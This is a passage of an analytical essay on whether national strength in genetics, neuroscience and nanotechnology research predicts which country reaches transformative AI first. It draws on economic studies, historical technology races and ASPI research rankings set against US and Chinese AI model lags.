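| 2007 method, relatedness taken from countries | 0.685 | 0.062 |
| Best version for each task | 0.770 | 0.076 |

Relatedness clearly helps identify where an industry is located but does little to predict where it will grow, since even the best version leaves more than 92 percent of the variation in growth unexplained. The original method, which calculates relatedness from countries' portfolios, adds only 0.002 to the baseline for growth. About a fifth of all versions predicted growth no better than a typical version in which Li and Neffke had assigned random relatedness values.

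Problems with the data explain some of this. Dun & Bradstreet, the business-information firm that collected the figures, updates some records more slowly than others, so measured growth is noisy and no model could have predicted it well. Li and Neffke's data on foreign economies are also poorer than their American data, which may have weakened the country version. They also left out industries that were new to a city, whereas the earlier studies were mostly about entry. The growth result therefore doesn't refute the finding that places enter related activities.

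It is still the more relevant result for AI. The United States and China have both worked on AI for years, so asking which will get further is more like asking where an existing industry will grow than asking who will start one. Li and Neffke warned that officials who chose industries by predicted growth would often choose ones that never took off and miss ones that did.

They suggested using relatedness for diagnosis instead. If an industry fits a city well but is small there, something else must be holding it back, and it makes sense to look for the cause. The same could be done with countries. If a country excelled in every science close to AI but had no frontier models, it might lack capital or chips, neither of which more research spending would provide directly.

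### Whether science comes before technology

The enabling-fields argument holds only if a country first becomes strong in the sciences and then, because of this, in the technology. In *Unfolding the innovation system for the development of countries*, Pugliese, Cimini and colleagues (2019) looked for such a sequence in national data on scientific papers, patents and exports.

Pugliese and colleagues took every pair of activities, for example papers in one branch of physics and patents in one class of electronics. For each pair, they calculated how likely a country with an advantage in one was to have an advantage in the other some years later. Rich countries do many things well, so many pairs will appear together even if the activities are unrelated. To allow for this, they compared each value with those in randomised data that kept each country's number of strengths and each activity's number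 of strong countries. They then counted the pairs whose link was so strong that it would arise in the randomised data at most 1 percent of the time. If two groups of activities were unrelated, about 1 percent of the pairs between them would pass this test.

Of exports, patents and science, patents best predicted a country's later strengths. A country's technological strengths, as measured by patents, predicted both its later exports and its later scientific strengths, most strongly after about 20 years. Science was the least predictive, and a country's scientific strengths in a given year did not predict which technologies it would be strong in later. Success in exporting desktop computers, for example, went together with strength in many fields of patenting but only a few fields of science, and those barely exceeded the level of chance.

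Pugliese, Cimini and colleagues (2017) wrote more bluntly in their preprint that the data did not support a "naive knowledge flow" from science to patents to products. They dropped the phrase from the published version and switched their measure of science from citations to the number of papers. The ranking of science, patents and products stayed the same, so the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one measure.

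This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that a government can pay for papers now and expect the matching technology later. It is also a reason to distrust correlations between a country's science and its technology, since the technology may have come first. AI, for example, may have preceded some neuroscience research.

But Pugliese and colleagues cautioned that their results don't show that science has no effect on technology. Their explanation is that scientific results are public, so a firm anywhere can turn them into patents, but when a new technology makes new science possible, the scientists who benefit are more likely to be nearby. They mention the World Wide Web, which scientists invented at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and which then spread into every field. A comparison of countries can't detect an effect that spreads this way. Their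 data on papers also cover only 1996 to 2013, so an effect of science on patents that takes 20 years to appear would be hard to detect. If their explanation is right, the first premise of the enabling-fields argument, that research leads to the technology, could be true while the third is false, because the country that paid for the research doesn't keep the benefit.

### What public research money buys

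The studies discussed so far are about strengths that countries already have. The second premise is about money, and the evidence on it is better because economists have found situations in which chance decided who got funding.

Governments tend to fund research that already looks promising, so funding could be linked to later inventions even if it achieved nothing. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of research. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute then funds them in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of nearly the same quality. If chance alone decided, half of the borderline applications in any research area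 would be funded. In some years more than half are funded, which gives the area a windfall, and in other years fewer than half are.

Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls, within 25 applications either side of the cut-off, to estimate the effect of extra funding. Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and life-science patents up to 2012. An additional $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. The average grant was worth about $1.6 million, so that is roughly one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate varied between versions of the study. *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), gave 3.1 patents, while a revised working paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) gave 2.3. These figures imply a cost of between $3.2 million and $4.3 million per patent.

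So public research money does produce technology, and this is one of the firmest causal results in the economics of science. Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This gives some support to the enabling-fields argument, since genetics funding might contribute to AI in the same way. But Azoulay and colleagues counted only patents in chemistry, drugs and medicine, so they couldn't have detected such an effect. Cancer research is also much more closely related to diabetes than to computing.

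The benefits of research funding can take a long time to appear. Within 15 years, more than 60 percent of grants from the NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute had produced research cited in a patent. Only 20 percent of grants from its mental health institute, which is closer to neuroscience, had done so. Azoulay and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the mental health money less effective, since some diseases are harder to treat with a patentable product. Even 20 years after the award, fewer than 5 percent of all grants had produced research cited in a patent on an approved drug.

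In a race between countries, it matters most who owned the patents, but Azoulay and colleagues counted private companies' patents whether the companies were American or foreign. An unknown share of the 2.7 patents they attributed to American spending therefore went to foreign companies. According to a summary by SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and Columbia analysed 365,380 NIH grants in a related study. Only 8.4 percent of the grants led directly to a patent, usually owned by a university or hospital, but about 30.8 percent produced research that private companies' patents cited. Companies mostly learn from publicly funded science by reading it, which foreign companies can do as well as American ones.

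Public money could also work by changing what companies spend. It might "crowd out" private research, if firms let the state pay for projects they would have done anyway, or "crowd in" more of it. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied this with data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. They relied on changes in defence research funding, because military budgets rise and fall largely for foreign policy reasons that have little to do with how promising an industry looks. They found that public funding crowded in private research. When government funding for research in an industry rose by 10 percent, privately funded research rose by about 5 percent.

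This supports the second premise, since a government gets more research than it pays for. But Moretti and colleagues also found some evidence that the extra public money increased private research in the same industry in other countries. Firms in a rival country may therefore respond to a national programme by spending more on research themselves.

### How far the knowledge travels

In economics, a knowledge spillover is a benefit that research brings to people who did not pay for it. The third premise holds only if spillovers stay mostly within the country where the research was done, at least for a while, and a good deal of evidence indicates that they do.

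The standard method for measuring how far knowledge travels comes from Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993). When a patent cites an earlier one, its inventors probably learned something from it, so the addresses on the two patents show how far the knowledge went. But some industries cluster. Car makers, for example, are concentrated in a few cities and would often cite one another's patents even if distance made no difference. Jaffe and colleagues therefore matched each citing patent with a control, a patent from the same period and a similar field that didn't cite the original. Distance matters if citing patents come from the same place as the original more often than the controls do.

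Knowledge did tend to stay near where it originated, most clearly within the same metropolitan area, and this effect faded very slowly. There was also no evidence that more basic inventions spread faster than others, although one might have expected general knowledge to travel best. This helps defenders of the argument, because the enabling fields consist largely of basic research.

The result depends on how good the controls are. If the "similar field" they come from is too broad, they will miss some of the clustering, and the difference will look like a spillover. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean raised this objection in a 2005 article, which AcaWiki summarises in *Patent citations and the geography of knowledge spillovers*. With controls from narrower fields, the effect within cities and states largely disappeared, but the effect of national borders remained. The enabling-fields argument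 relies on this national effect because it concerns countries.

Local effects also persist. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers* is a study of clusters of research laboratories in the north-eastern United States. Later patents that cited work from a cluster were four to six times as likely to come from that cluster as similar patents that didn't cite it. Even with a ratio this large, most use of the knowledge can happen elsewhere. For example, if 2 percent of the comparison patents came from the cluster, 8 to 12 percent of the citing patents would, and the other 90 percent or so would come from elsewhere.

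Patents may also be a poor model for AI because AI researchers have published many of their methods as papers and code. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared the topics of Chinese and American papers over time in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* Chinese researchers used to take up topics later than Americans did, but by 2018 the delay had disappeared, though China was still behind on measures of quality. Min and colleagues credit open access to papers and algorithms, Chinese researchers abroad and those who returned, and weak protection of data, but their comparison can't separate these causes. The American lead in knowing what to work on lasted a few years at most, compared with lags of 20 years in Pugliese and colleagues' data.

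Brookings was more pessimistic about latecomers in its essay on technological leadership. It argued that countries can rarely skip a general purpose technology such as electricity, because each one builds on the last, so a country must catch up before it can overtake. It also estimated that the time from invention to widespread use fell from about 80 years for the steam engine to 40 for electricity and 20 for information technology. If so, catching up has become much quicker. Together, the two claims suggest that a lead is necessary but doesn't last long.

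### Specialised countries and first countries

None of these studies directly gives values for how close AI is to genetics, neuroscience or nanotechnology, and nobody can calculate a density for AI without them. Earlier work cited by Min and colleagues found that recent AI papers refer mainly to mathematics and computer science. This suggests that these two fields would have the highest relatedness to AI, and neither is a separate item on the list of enabling fields.

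Even with the right values, density would be the wrong measure for predicting which country will be first, because it leaves out size. Suppose 5 percent of the world's papers are about nanotechnology. A small country that publishes 2,000 nanotechnology papers out of 20,000 counts as specialised, because its share is 10 percent. A large country with 40,000 out of a million has a share of only 4 percent, so it doesn't count as specialised, even though it publishes 20 times as many nanotechnology papers.

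Economists divide by size so that they can compare Denmark with the United States, but this can hide the strengths that the enabling-fields argument depends on. A country that published 30 percent of the world's papers in every field would lead the world in genetics, neuroscience, nanotechnology and AI research, as the argument requires. But each field would make up the same share of its papers as of the world's, so it would be specialised in nothing and its density would be zero for every target. In the regressions behind the principle of relatedness, it would count as having no relevant strengths.

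If every serious AI project has the same chance of reaching transformative AI first, the country with more projects is more likely to win. A country with 100 projects would beat a country with 10 with a probability of 100/110, or 91 percent. But suppose one of the 10 projects is so well equipped that it has the same chance as the other 109 combined. The country with 10 projects would then win 54 percent of the time. In a regression across 93 countries and hundreds of products, that one project would be an outlier with almost no influence on the result.

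## Earlier technologies and the countries that built them first

A single exceptional project barely affects a regression, but historians can study it in detail. For any past technology, they can ask which country led the science behind it, which spent the most on building it, which built it first and which gained the most. If the enabling-fields argument is right, the country that led the science should usually have built the technology first.

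A country leads a science when its researchers produce most of the important results, which they usually publish where foreigners can read them. This is different from funding a project, which means paying a team to build a particular thing. The team needs the published knowledge, but it also needs factories, materials and someone with the authority to decide what to build.

Each of the eight cases below involves an identifiable earlier science and serious work in at least two countries. The set deliberately mixes cases that seem to support the argument with cases that seem to count against it, and includes two state programmes that missed their main goals.

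| Technology | Led the earlier science | Spent most on building it | Built it first | Gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | no single country, though fission was a German discovery | United States | United States | United States |
| Synthetic dyes | Germany | Germany | Britain | Germany |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | United States and Japan | Netherlands | Netherlands | Netherlands |
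| Electronic computer | United States and Britain | United States | disputed | United States |
| Internet | United States and Britain | United States | United States | United States |
| Lithium-ion battery | United States, Britain and Japan | China | Japan | China |
| Computer that converses (goal of Japan's Fifth Generation project) | United States and Europe | United States | United States | too early to tell |
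| Simulated human brain (goal of the EU's Human Brain Project) | no single country | European Union | nobody yet | nobody yet |

### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found what seemed to be much lighter elements, as the American Institute of Physics recounts. Their former colleague Lise Meitner had fled Nazi persecution that summer. According to German History in Documents and Images, Hahn wrote to her in Sweden, where she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the first physical explanation, that the uranium nucleus had split. They published it in 1939. The United States tested the first atomic bomb six and a half years after the Berlin experiment.

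Germany's lead in nuclear physics is easy to overstate, although people often describe the atomic bomb as a race lost by the country that led the science. The American Institute of Physics describes nuclear physics in 1939 as the work of an international community whose leading members came from Denmark, France, Austria and the United States as well as Germany. By the time the Americans began building the bomb, they also had many of the physicists whom fascism had driven out of Europe. The bomb therefore shows that where a key discovery is made can be a poor guide to who will use it. It is weaker evidence that strength in physics didn't matter once construction began.

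The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $22 billion in 2008 dollars over five fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Germany spent roughly a thousandth as much on its own uranium research. Most of the American money went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Nobody knew which production method would work best, so the project's leaders paid for several at once, whereas a team with a small budget would have had to choose one. They also pursued more than one bomb design, so they had an alternative when the original design for the plutonium bomb turned out not to work.

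The bomb is therefore evidence that large state spending on a chosen goal helps, but not that a lead in the earlier science decides who is first. Even the evidence about spending is limited, because physicists already had good reason to think that a bomb was possible and knew which materials it would need. Money could then buy many attempts at problems that people could at least describe. Transformative AI would resemble the bomb in this respect if it mainly needed larger versions of present systems, but much less so if it needed an idea that nobody has had.

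The United States and Germany also differed in ways other than spending. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and Germany was under attack while American factories were not. The American lead lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

### Dyes and lithography machines

In 1856, William Perkin, an 18-year-old chemistry student in London, accidentally produced a purple dye while trying to make the malaria drug quinine. He patented it and opened a factory, and Britain led the new industry for some years. By 1914, German firms made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes, and Britain depended on them.

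Germany arguably led organic chemistry in 1856, when William Perkin made the synthetic dye mauve in London. Justus von Liebig had made the teaching laboratory the normal place to train a chemist in Germany, and Perkin's professor, August Wilhelm von Hofmann, was a German who had studied under him. The enabling-fields argument would therefore have predicted that Germany would make the dye first. It didn't, but it gained the most from the invention, and the story is usually told as one of Britain losing it. German universities supplied the dye firms with chemists, and the firms set up their own research laboratories. BASF spent 17 years and about 18 million marks turning a university synthesis of indigo into a product it could sell in 1897.

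If the dye industry is a guide, a lead in basic science may better predict which country will improve a technology over decades than which will make the first version, since a lucky student can do that. This is somewhat reassuring for a country that hopes to benefit from AI in the long run, but only if reaching transformative AI second is still valuable.

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints very fine patterns on chips using light of a much shorter wavelength than earlier machines used. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A Japanese researcher, Hiroo Kinoshita, projected the first images with such light in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories did much of the research that followed. In 1997, a group of chip companies led by Intel agreed to put about $250 million into work at three of them, Lawrence Livermore,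 Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia.

The Dutch company ASML joined the group in 1999 and eventually became the only firm to sell the machines, which every maker of the most advanced AI chips now needs. ASML took until the late 2010s to make them reliable enough for mass production, and says it spent more than €6 billion on research and development over those years. That is more than 20 times what the chip companies had put into the American laboratories. Intel, Samsung and TSMC also invested in ASML in 2012 to speed up the work.

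A forecaster in 1997 who looked at research would have named the United States, or perhaps Japan, which had two large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon. The better clue was which company would keep funding a product that repeatedly missed its deadlines, which national rankings of optics or nanotechnology wouldn't have measured. The United States kept some of the benefit of its research, since ASML makes the light sources in California and the US government has a say over where the machines go. Premise 3, that a lead stays in the country that paid for it, was therefore partly true for political control and mostly false for the industry.

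### American computing and Chinese batteries

American computing is the best historical case for the enabling-fields argument. The US Army paid for ENIAC, a general-purpose electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945. It was the first computer only by some definitions, since Konrad Zuse had a programmable machine with mechanical relays running in Berlin in 1941, and British codebreakers had an electronic one in 1944 that did only one kind of work. But over the next two decades, the US government bought more computers and funded more research on them than any other government.

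Much of this money was spent without a particular product in mind. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which soon funded whole university computer science departments. In 1969, ARPA's contractors connected the first computers of the ARPANET, which grew into the internet. ARPA wanted researchers to be able to share expensive machines, and nobody there had planned a worldwide network for the public. This example is much closer to the enabling-fields argument than the bomb is, because the government funded a field broadly and the research produced a technology it hadn't planned.

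British researchers also had the central idea, packet switching, in which a network cuts messages into small blocks and sends each one separately. Donald Davies at the National Physical Laboratory near London worked it out at about the same time as Paul Baran in California. Davies proposed a national network in the 1960s but got the money only for one inside his own laboratory. Both countries had similar knowledge, and funding for a project made the difference. The benefits of a technology can also spread far from where it was invented. The World Wide Web came from CERN, but American companies gained the most from it.

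The United States had by far the largest economy in the world in 1945 and 1969. A forecaster who ignored science and picked the largest economy would have correctly predicted which country would first build the atomic bomb and the internet.

The Chinese state's success with batteries is more recent. Researchers at Exxon in the United States, Oxford University and the Japanese company Asahi Kasei developed the chemistry of the lithium-ion battery, and Sony put the first one on sale in 1991. China's government began subsidising electric cars in 2009, and from 2015 to 2019 it tied the subsidies to a list of approved battery makers that left out the large South Korean firms. China now makes roughly three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion cells.

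Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, regards this as typical. In an article translated in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, he argues that China is relatively weak at making original breakthroughs ("from 0 to 1") and strong at improving and selling what already exists ("from 1 to 10"). His examples include electric cars, high-speed rail and mobile payments. He therefore advises the government to put less weight on basic research and to create demand for AI through its own departments and companies.

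Huang's explanation is that Chinese culture has valued useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. This seems too convenient, since he also accepts that China has become a world leader in the quantity and quality of its papers, and an old tradition can't easily explain a change that took a few decades. Whatever the reason, state support brought China most of the battery industry, but only after others had built the technology. A country could similarly gain the most from transformative AI without reaching it first.

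### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan is one of two governments that have tried to build something close to transformative AI. In 1982, it began a ten-year programme to develop a "fifth generation" of computers. *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) described the original aim as a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, and the programme as a multibillion-dollar effort on the scale of the Moon landings. The actual budget was far smaller. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports a budget of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and around 100 young engineers. Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost more than 30 times as much.

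The engineers bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. Because this takes many steps of inference, they designed machines with many processors working in parallel. By 1989, the project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, described parallel processing as the main goal, which no longer included language comprehension. A critic told the Los Angeles Times that the Japanese had promised 1,000 processors and reached 64. They later built a machine with 512, the largest described in the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*.

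None of this gave Japan the lead. When the project ended in 1992, the New York Times reported that it had missed many of its goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted, and that the government would give the software away to anyone, including foreigners. The article, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, attributes this to a change in the industry's direction that made the technical path chosen in 1982 the wrong one ten years later, though it had looked wise at the time. American companies eventually built computers that converse, but they used neural networks, which were not part of the project's plan.

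Some judgements of the project are kinder. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive and that its purpose was basic research for the benefit of all countries. The computer scientist David Warren, one of its outside evaluators, credited it with a major scientific impact. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considered the spread of knowledge to others its most important benefit. But benefits shared with other countries don't give one country the lead that a government trying to be first wants.

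In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren wrote that the organisers had run basic research like an industrial development project, fixing its phases, milestones and machines in advance, and so could not easily change course. The Fifth Generation project largely committed to one method while allowing its goal to change, whereas the Manhattan Project had pursued a fixed goal by several methods. With a budget 30 times as large, the Fifth Generation project could perhaps have paid for a second method, but only if someone had recognised that it needed one.

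### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, is an even closer test, because neuroscience is one of the four enabling fields. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within ten years. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project was promised €1 billion and received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. The official evaluation, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes the whole €607 million as EU funding, probably by mistake, since the project's brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, says the sum includes partners' contributions.

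The Human Brain Project didn't simulate a human brain. One of its most detailed maps covers a single region of the hippocampus, with about 5 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In 2014, early in the project, Markram and two colleagues cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The next year, the board replaced the three leaders with a larger committee.

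By ordinary academic measures, the results were good. Pipa and colleagues count more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 new companies, as well as a detailed atlas of the brain and EBRAINS, a collection of data and software used by neuroscientists around the world. They judge the project a success at building research infrastructure, but it fell short of what Markram had promised.

Critics quoted by Scientific American said the Human Brain Project lacked a conceptual breakthrough and a clear list of questions. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that it would have been funded "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, large public budgets may attract the people who promise the most, who aren't always those closest to succeeding. The project supports premise 2 of the enabling-fields argument if output is measured in papers, because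 European funding produced a strong decade of neuroscience publications. But a ranking of countries by publications would not show whether anyone had come closer to simulating a brain.

### Jeffrey Ding on spreading a technology

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people suppose. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that the larger gains come over decades, as ordinary firms throughout the economy learn to use the technology, and that they go to the country where this happens most widely. The more familiar account is that a country becomes powerful by inventing such a technology or dominating the new industry around it.

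Ding argues that new technologies spread through a country's economy because of its "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the dye industry and had the best chemists, yet the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to Americans spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by a wide base of mechanical engineers. He gives a similar explanation for the late twentieth century, when Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but the United States put computers to use more widely.

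Ding applies the theory to AI and concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China because it is more likely to have AI engineers throughout its economy. This seems to contradict Huang, who thinks China's strength is putting technology to use, but they are partly discussing different things. Huang's examples are mostly particular products, such as cars and trains, which one industry can perfect, while Ding is concerned with a technology that hospitals, farms and insurance offices must all adopt. Deciding between them for AI would require comparing how many ordinary firms in each country use it well, which counts of electric cars or AI papers don't measure.

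Ding's theory explains economic power and does not predict which country will build transformative AI first. It still matters here because one country could build such a system and another could put it to use. But AI might break the pattern. The theory attributes slow adoption to a shortage of human engineers, and an AI system able to do most engineering could make that shortage less important. Being first would then be worth more than it was with electricity, though factories, laws and customers' habits would still take time to change.

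### Mark Zachary Taylor and "creative insecurity"

Premise 2 assumes that governments can buy a technological lead if they choose to, but it doesn't explain why only some choose to. In *The Politics of Innovation* (2016), Mark Zachary Taylor, a political scientist then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that new technology creates losers as well as winners, and that the losers, such as established firms and their workers, use politics to resist it. In his account, leaders overcome this resistance when they fear foreign enemies, or being cut off from imports, more than they fear conflict at home, a condition he calls creative insecurity.

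He arrived at the theory because the usual explanations seemed to fail. His lecture slides *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* (2018) list 20 countries that had been solid democracies for at least 30 years and were still poor or middling innovators, including Botswana, India, Italy and Norway. He concludes that good domestic institutions are neither necessary nor sufficient. He includes research subsidies among the relevant policies, so his theory implies that funding alone is not enough. It holds that countries also need networks that carry practical know-how across borders, for example through foreign training and visits to factories abroad.

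Taylor measures the balance of threats by signs such as strikes, inequality, recent wars and dependence on imported food and energy. His five "rapid innovators" since 1970 are Finland, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, most of which have had a much stronger or hostile neighbour. He finds that countries with more serious military disputes innovated faster between 1975 and 1995, but the relationship is modest. None of the correlations on his chart is above 0.35, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation.

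Several of the cases above fit the theory. Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet satellite led to ARPA. In response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, Britain launched the Alvey programme, American firms formed a research consortium, and the Pentagon paid for intelligent military systems. A national programme can therefore strengthen a country's rivals. Moretti and colleagues similarly found that public research money in one country increased private research in others.

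The theory of creative insecurity has two weaknesses as a forecast. The United States and China now each regard the other as a serious threat, so the theory raises expectations for both and does little to distinguish them. It also explains a country's overall rate of innovation, measured by patents, and Taiwan or Finland can do very well on that measure without being first to develop a major technology.

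### How the choice of cases affects the result

The table lists six technologies besides the two unfulfilled state programmes. The country or countries that led the science were clearly first with only one of them, the internet, and arguably with a second, the computer. The battery could generously count as a third, because Japan had a share in the science. But the biggest spender gained the most in all six cases.

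Neither count is persuasive evidence. Spending often follows success, as it did when German dye firms paid for their laboratories out of profits, so the perfect score for spending may partly reflect success leading to spending. The poor score for science depends on which cases people retell. Cases where a country made a discovery and a rival built the technology are retold more often than cases where one country did both, because they make better stories and because politicians who want more money for industry have a reason to repeat them.

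The distortion can be large. Suppose the country that led in the science was first to build 70 of 100 technologies. If writers retell half of the 30 cases in which another country was first, but only a tenth of the other 70, readers will hear of 15 cases in which the leader lost and 7 in which it won. They will conclude that the leader loses 68 percent of the time, although it actually won 70 percent of the time.

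For state programmes, the bias is the opposite, because people remember the triumphs. Some policymakers who wanted a concentrated effort on energy cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings, which cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, as examples of what such investment can achieve. At the time, the Congressional Research Service compared both with the federal energy research programmes of the 1970s, which also responded to a national crisis but which people generally regard as less successful.

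A fairer test would start with a list compiled for another purpose, such as every technology in a standard encyclopaedia or every state research programme above a certain budget. The researcher would also have to choose the year in which to measure each country's science before looking up which country built each technology first. For fission, choosing 1942 instead of 1938 changes the answer.

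## Research rankings compared with today's strongest AI models

The Critical Technology Tracker (ASPI, 2023), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, ranks countries by their research in dozens of technologies that ASPI considers important for security and the economy, with records going back to 2003. Comparing these rankings with the AI models that companies have released since 2023 tests the enabling-fields argument on recent data. The country with the strongest models does not lead today's research rankings, but it did lead those of twenty years ago.

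### Government programmes

Few governments publish a total for everything they spend on genetics or neuroscience, so comparisons usually rely on the budgets of well-known programmes.

| Field | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | All of Us: about $540 million in 2023, less since | precision medicine plan: reportedly 60 billion yuan over 15 years from 2016 | Genome of Europe: about €45 million from 2024 | UK Biobank sequencing: £200 million, half of it from drug companies |
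| Neuroscience | BRAIN Initiative: $680 million in 2023, $321 million in 2025 | China Brain Project: about 5 billion yuan for 2021–2025 | Human Brain Project: €607 million over ten years, including partners | ARIA programme on brain interfaces: £69 million |
| Nanotechnology | National Nanotechnology Initiative: about $2 billion a year | no comparable total | Graphene Flagship: €1 billion planned over ten years | National Graphene Institute: £61 million |

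All of Us collects DNA and health records from Americans, and the BRAIN Initiative develops tools for mapping brains and recording their activity. ARIA is a British agency that funds high-risk research.

The American programmes are the largest in neuroscience and nanotechnology. From 2021 to 2025, the National Institutes of Health put about $2.6 billion into the BRAIN Initiative, roughly three and a half times the $750 million or so that China planned to spend on its Brain Project over the same years. Research costs less in China, which probably reduces the real difference to about two to one. In genetics, the reported Chinese plan would have averaged 4 billion yuan a year (about $600 million at the time), slightly more than All of Us received in 2023, but it is unclear how much the government actually spent.

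Programmes like these can be a small part of what a country spends on a field. The National Institutes of Health class more than $10 billion of their grants each year as neuroscience, and the BRAIN Initiative made up about 3 percent of that total in 2025. The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no fund of its own. Its budget is the sum of what about 30 federal agencies report as nanotechnology, so it can grow when an agency relabels a chemistry project.

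By ASPI's count, China leads research in nanotechnology and in part of neuroscience, although these budgets alone would suggest a US lead in both fields. Either funding predicts research leadership less reliably than premise 2 implies, or these budgets leave out most of China's spending. The second explanation seems likelier, because Chinese research money also flows through universities, provincial governments and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ASPI cites a projection that China's public spending on research and development will overtake America's by 2028, and now thinks this will happen sooner.

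### High-impact research

ASPI ranks countries in each technology by the number of high-impact papers they produced. It defines these as the most-cited 10 percent of papers on that technology from a five-year period.

| Period | Technologies tracked | Led by the United States | Led by China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2007 | 64 | 60 | 3 |
| 2019–2023 | 64 | 7 | 57 |
| 2020–2024 | 74 | 8 | 66 |
| 2021–2025 | 74 | 5 | 69 |

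China's rise from 57 to 66 technologies mostly reflects a longer list. ASPI (2025) added ten technologies, of which China led eight, and China also overtook the United States in small satellites. China led 89 percent of the list both before and after. The later rise to 69 was a real change, as China overtook the United States in genetic engineering, natural language processing (software that works with human language), and nuclear medicine and radiotherapy. The change in numbers of papers may have been small, because the American lead in all three had been narrow.

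China leads in genetic engineering, nanoscale materials and every AI technology on the list. The lead in neuroscience, the fourth enabling field, is split, to the extent that the tracker covers it. China leads in brain-computer interfaces, while the United States leads in neuroprosthetics, devices such as cochlear implants that replace a lost function of the nervous system. In the 2020–2024 data, the top seven institutions in neuroprosthetics were all American and none of the top ten was Chinese. Both technologies are branches of engineering, so a country could lead in either without knowing much more than others about how the brain thinks.

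ASPI classifies a technology as at high risk of monopoly when one country publishes more than three times as much high-impact research as its nearest competitor and has at least eight of the top ten institutions. China met both conditions in 41 of the 74 technologies in 2021–2025, including machine learning and brain-computer interfaces.

Europe is some way behind the top two countries. Counted as a single country, the EU leads in three technologies, and Germany, its strongest member, is among the top five countries in 27. Britain leads in none, and the number in which it is among the top five rose from 36 to 48 and then fell to 40 in two years. The longer list of technologies explains some of the rise, but these swings also suggest that the countries below the top two are close together.

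The research behind China's 69 first places overlaps, because many papers count towards several technologies. ASPI's 2025 dataset contained more than 9 million entries but only 7.7 million different papers. A country that is strong in machine learning will therefore also tend to do well in data analytics and computer vision.

Citation counts can also overstate the standing of a country with many researchers who cite one another. The economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in 2024 that researchers in China favoured work from their own country more than researchers in any other major country did. After they corrected for this, China ranked fourth in the world for citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their ranking covers science as a whole rather than the fields on ASPI's list. A three-to-one lead would probably survive a similar correction, but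 a narrow lead might not, and China's lead in genetic engineering is probably narrow.

### The strongest models

The best models have been American since 2023, although ASPI's ranking would lead us to expect them to be Chinese. In Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The mismatch is greatest in the research closest to the models. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was one of ten technologies ASPI added in 2025, and China already had a high risk of monopoly in it. The United States led natural language processing until the 2021–2025 count, so a supporter of the argument could say that field is the better match. But both fields include research on language models, and it is hard to justify choosing one over the other without relying on knowledge of who built the best models.

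The table below updates the comparison with lags calculated from Epoch AI's release dates and its scores as of 1 September 2026. It gives two lags, in months, for each Chinese model that set a new Chinese record in 2026. The first is the time since the latest American record that the model beat, and the second is the time since an American model first scored at least as high.

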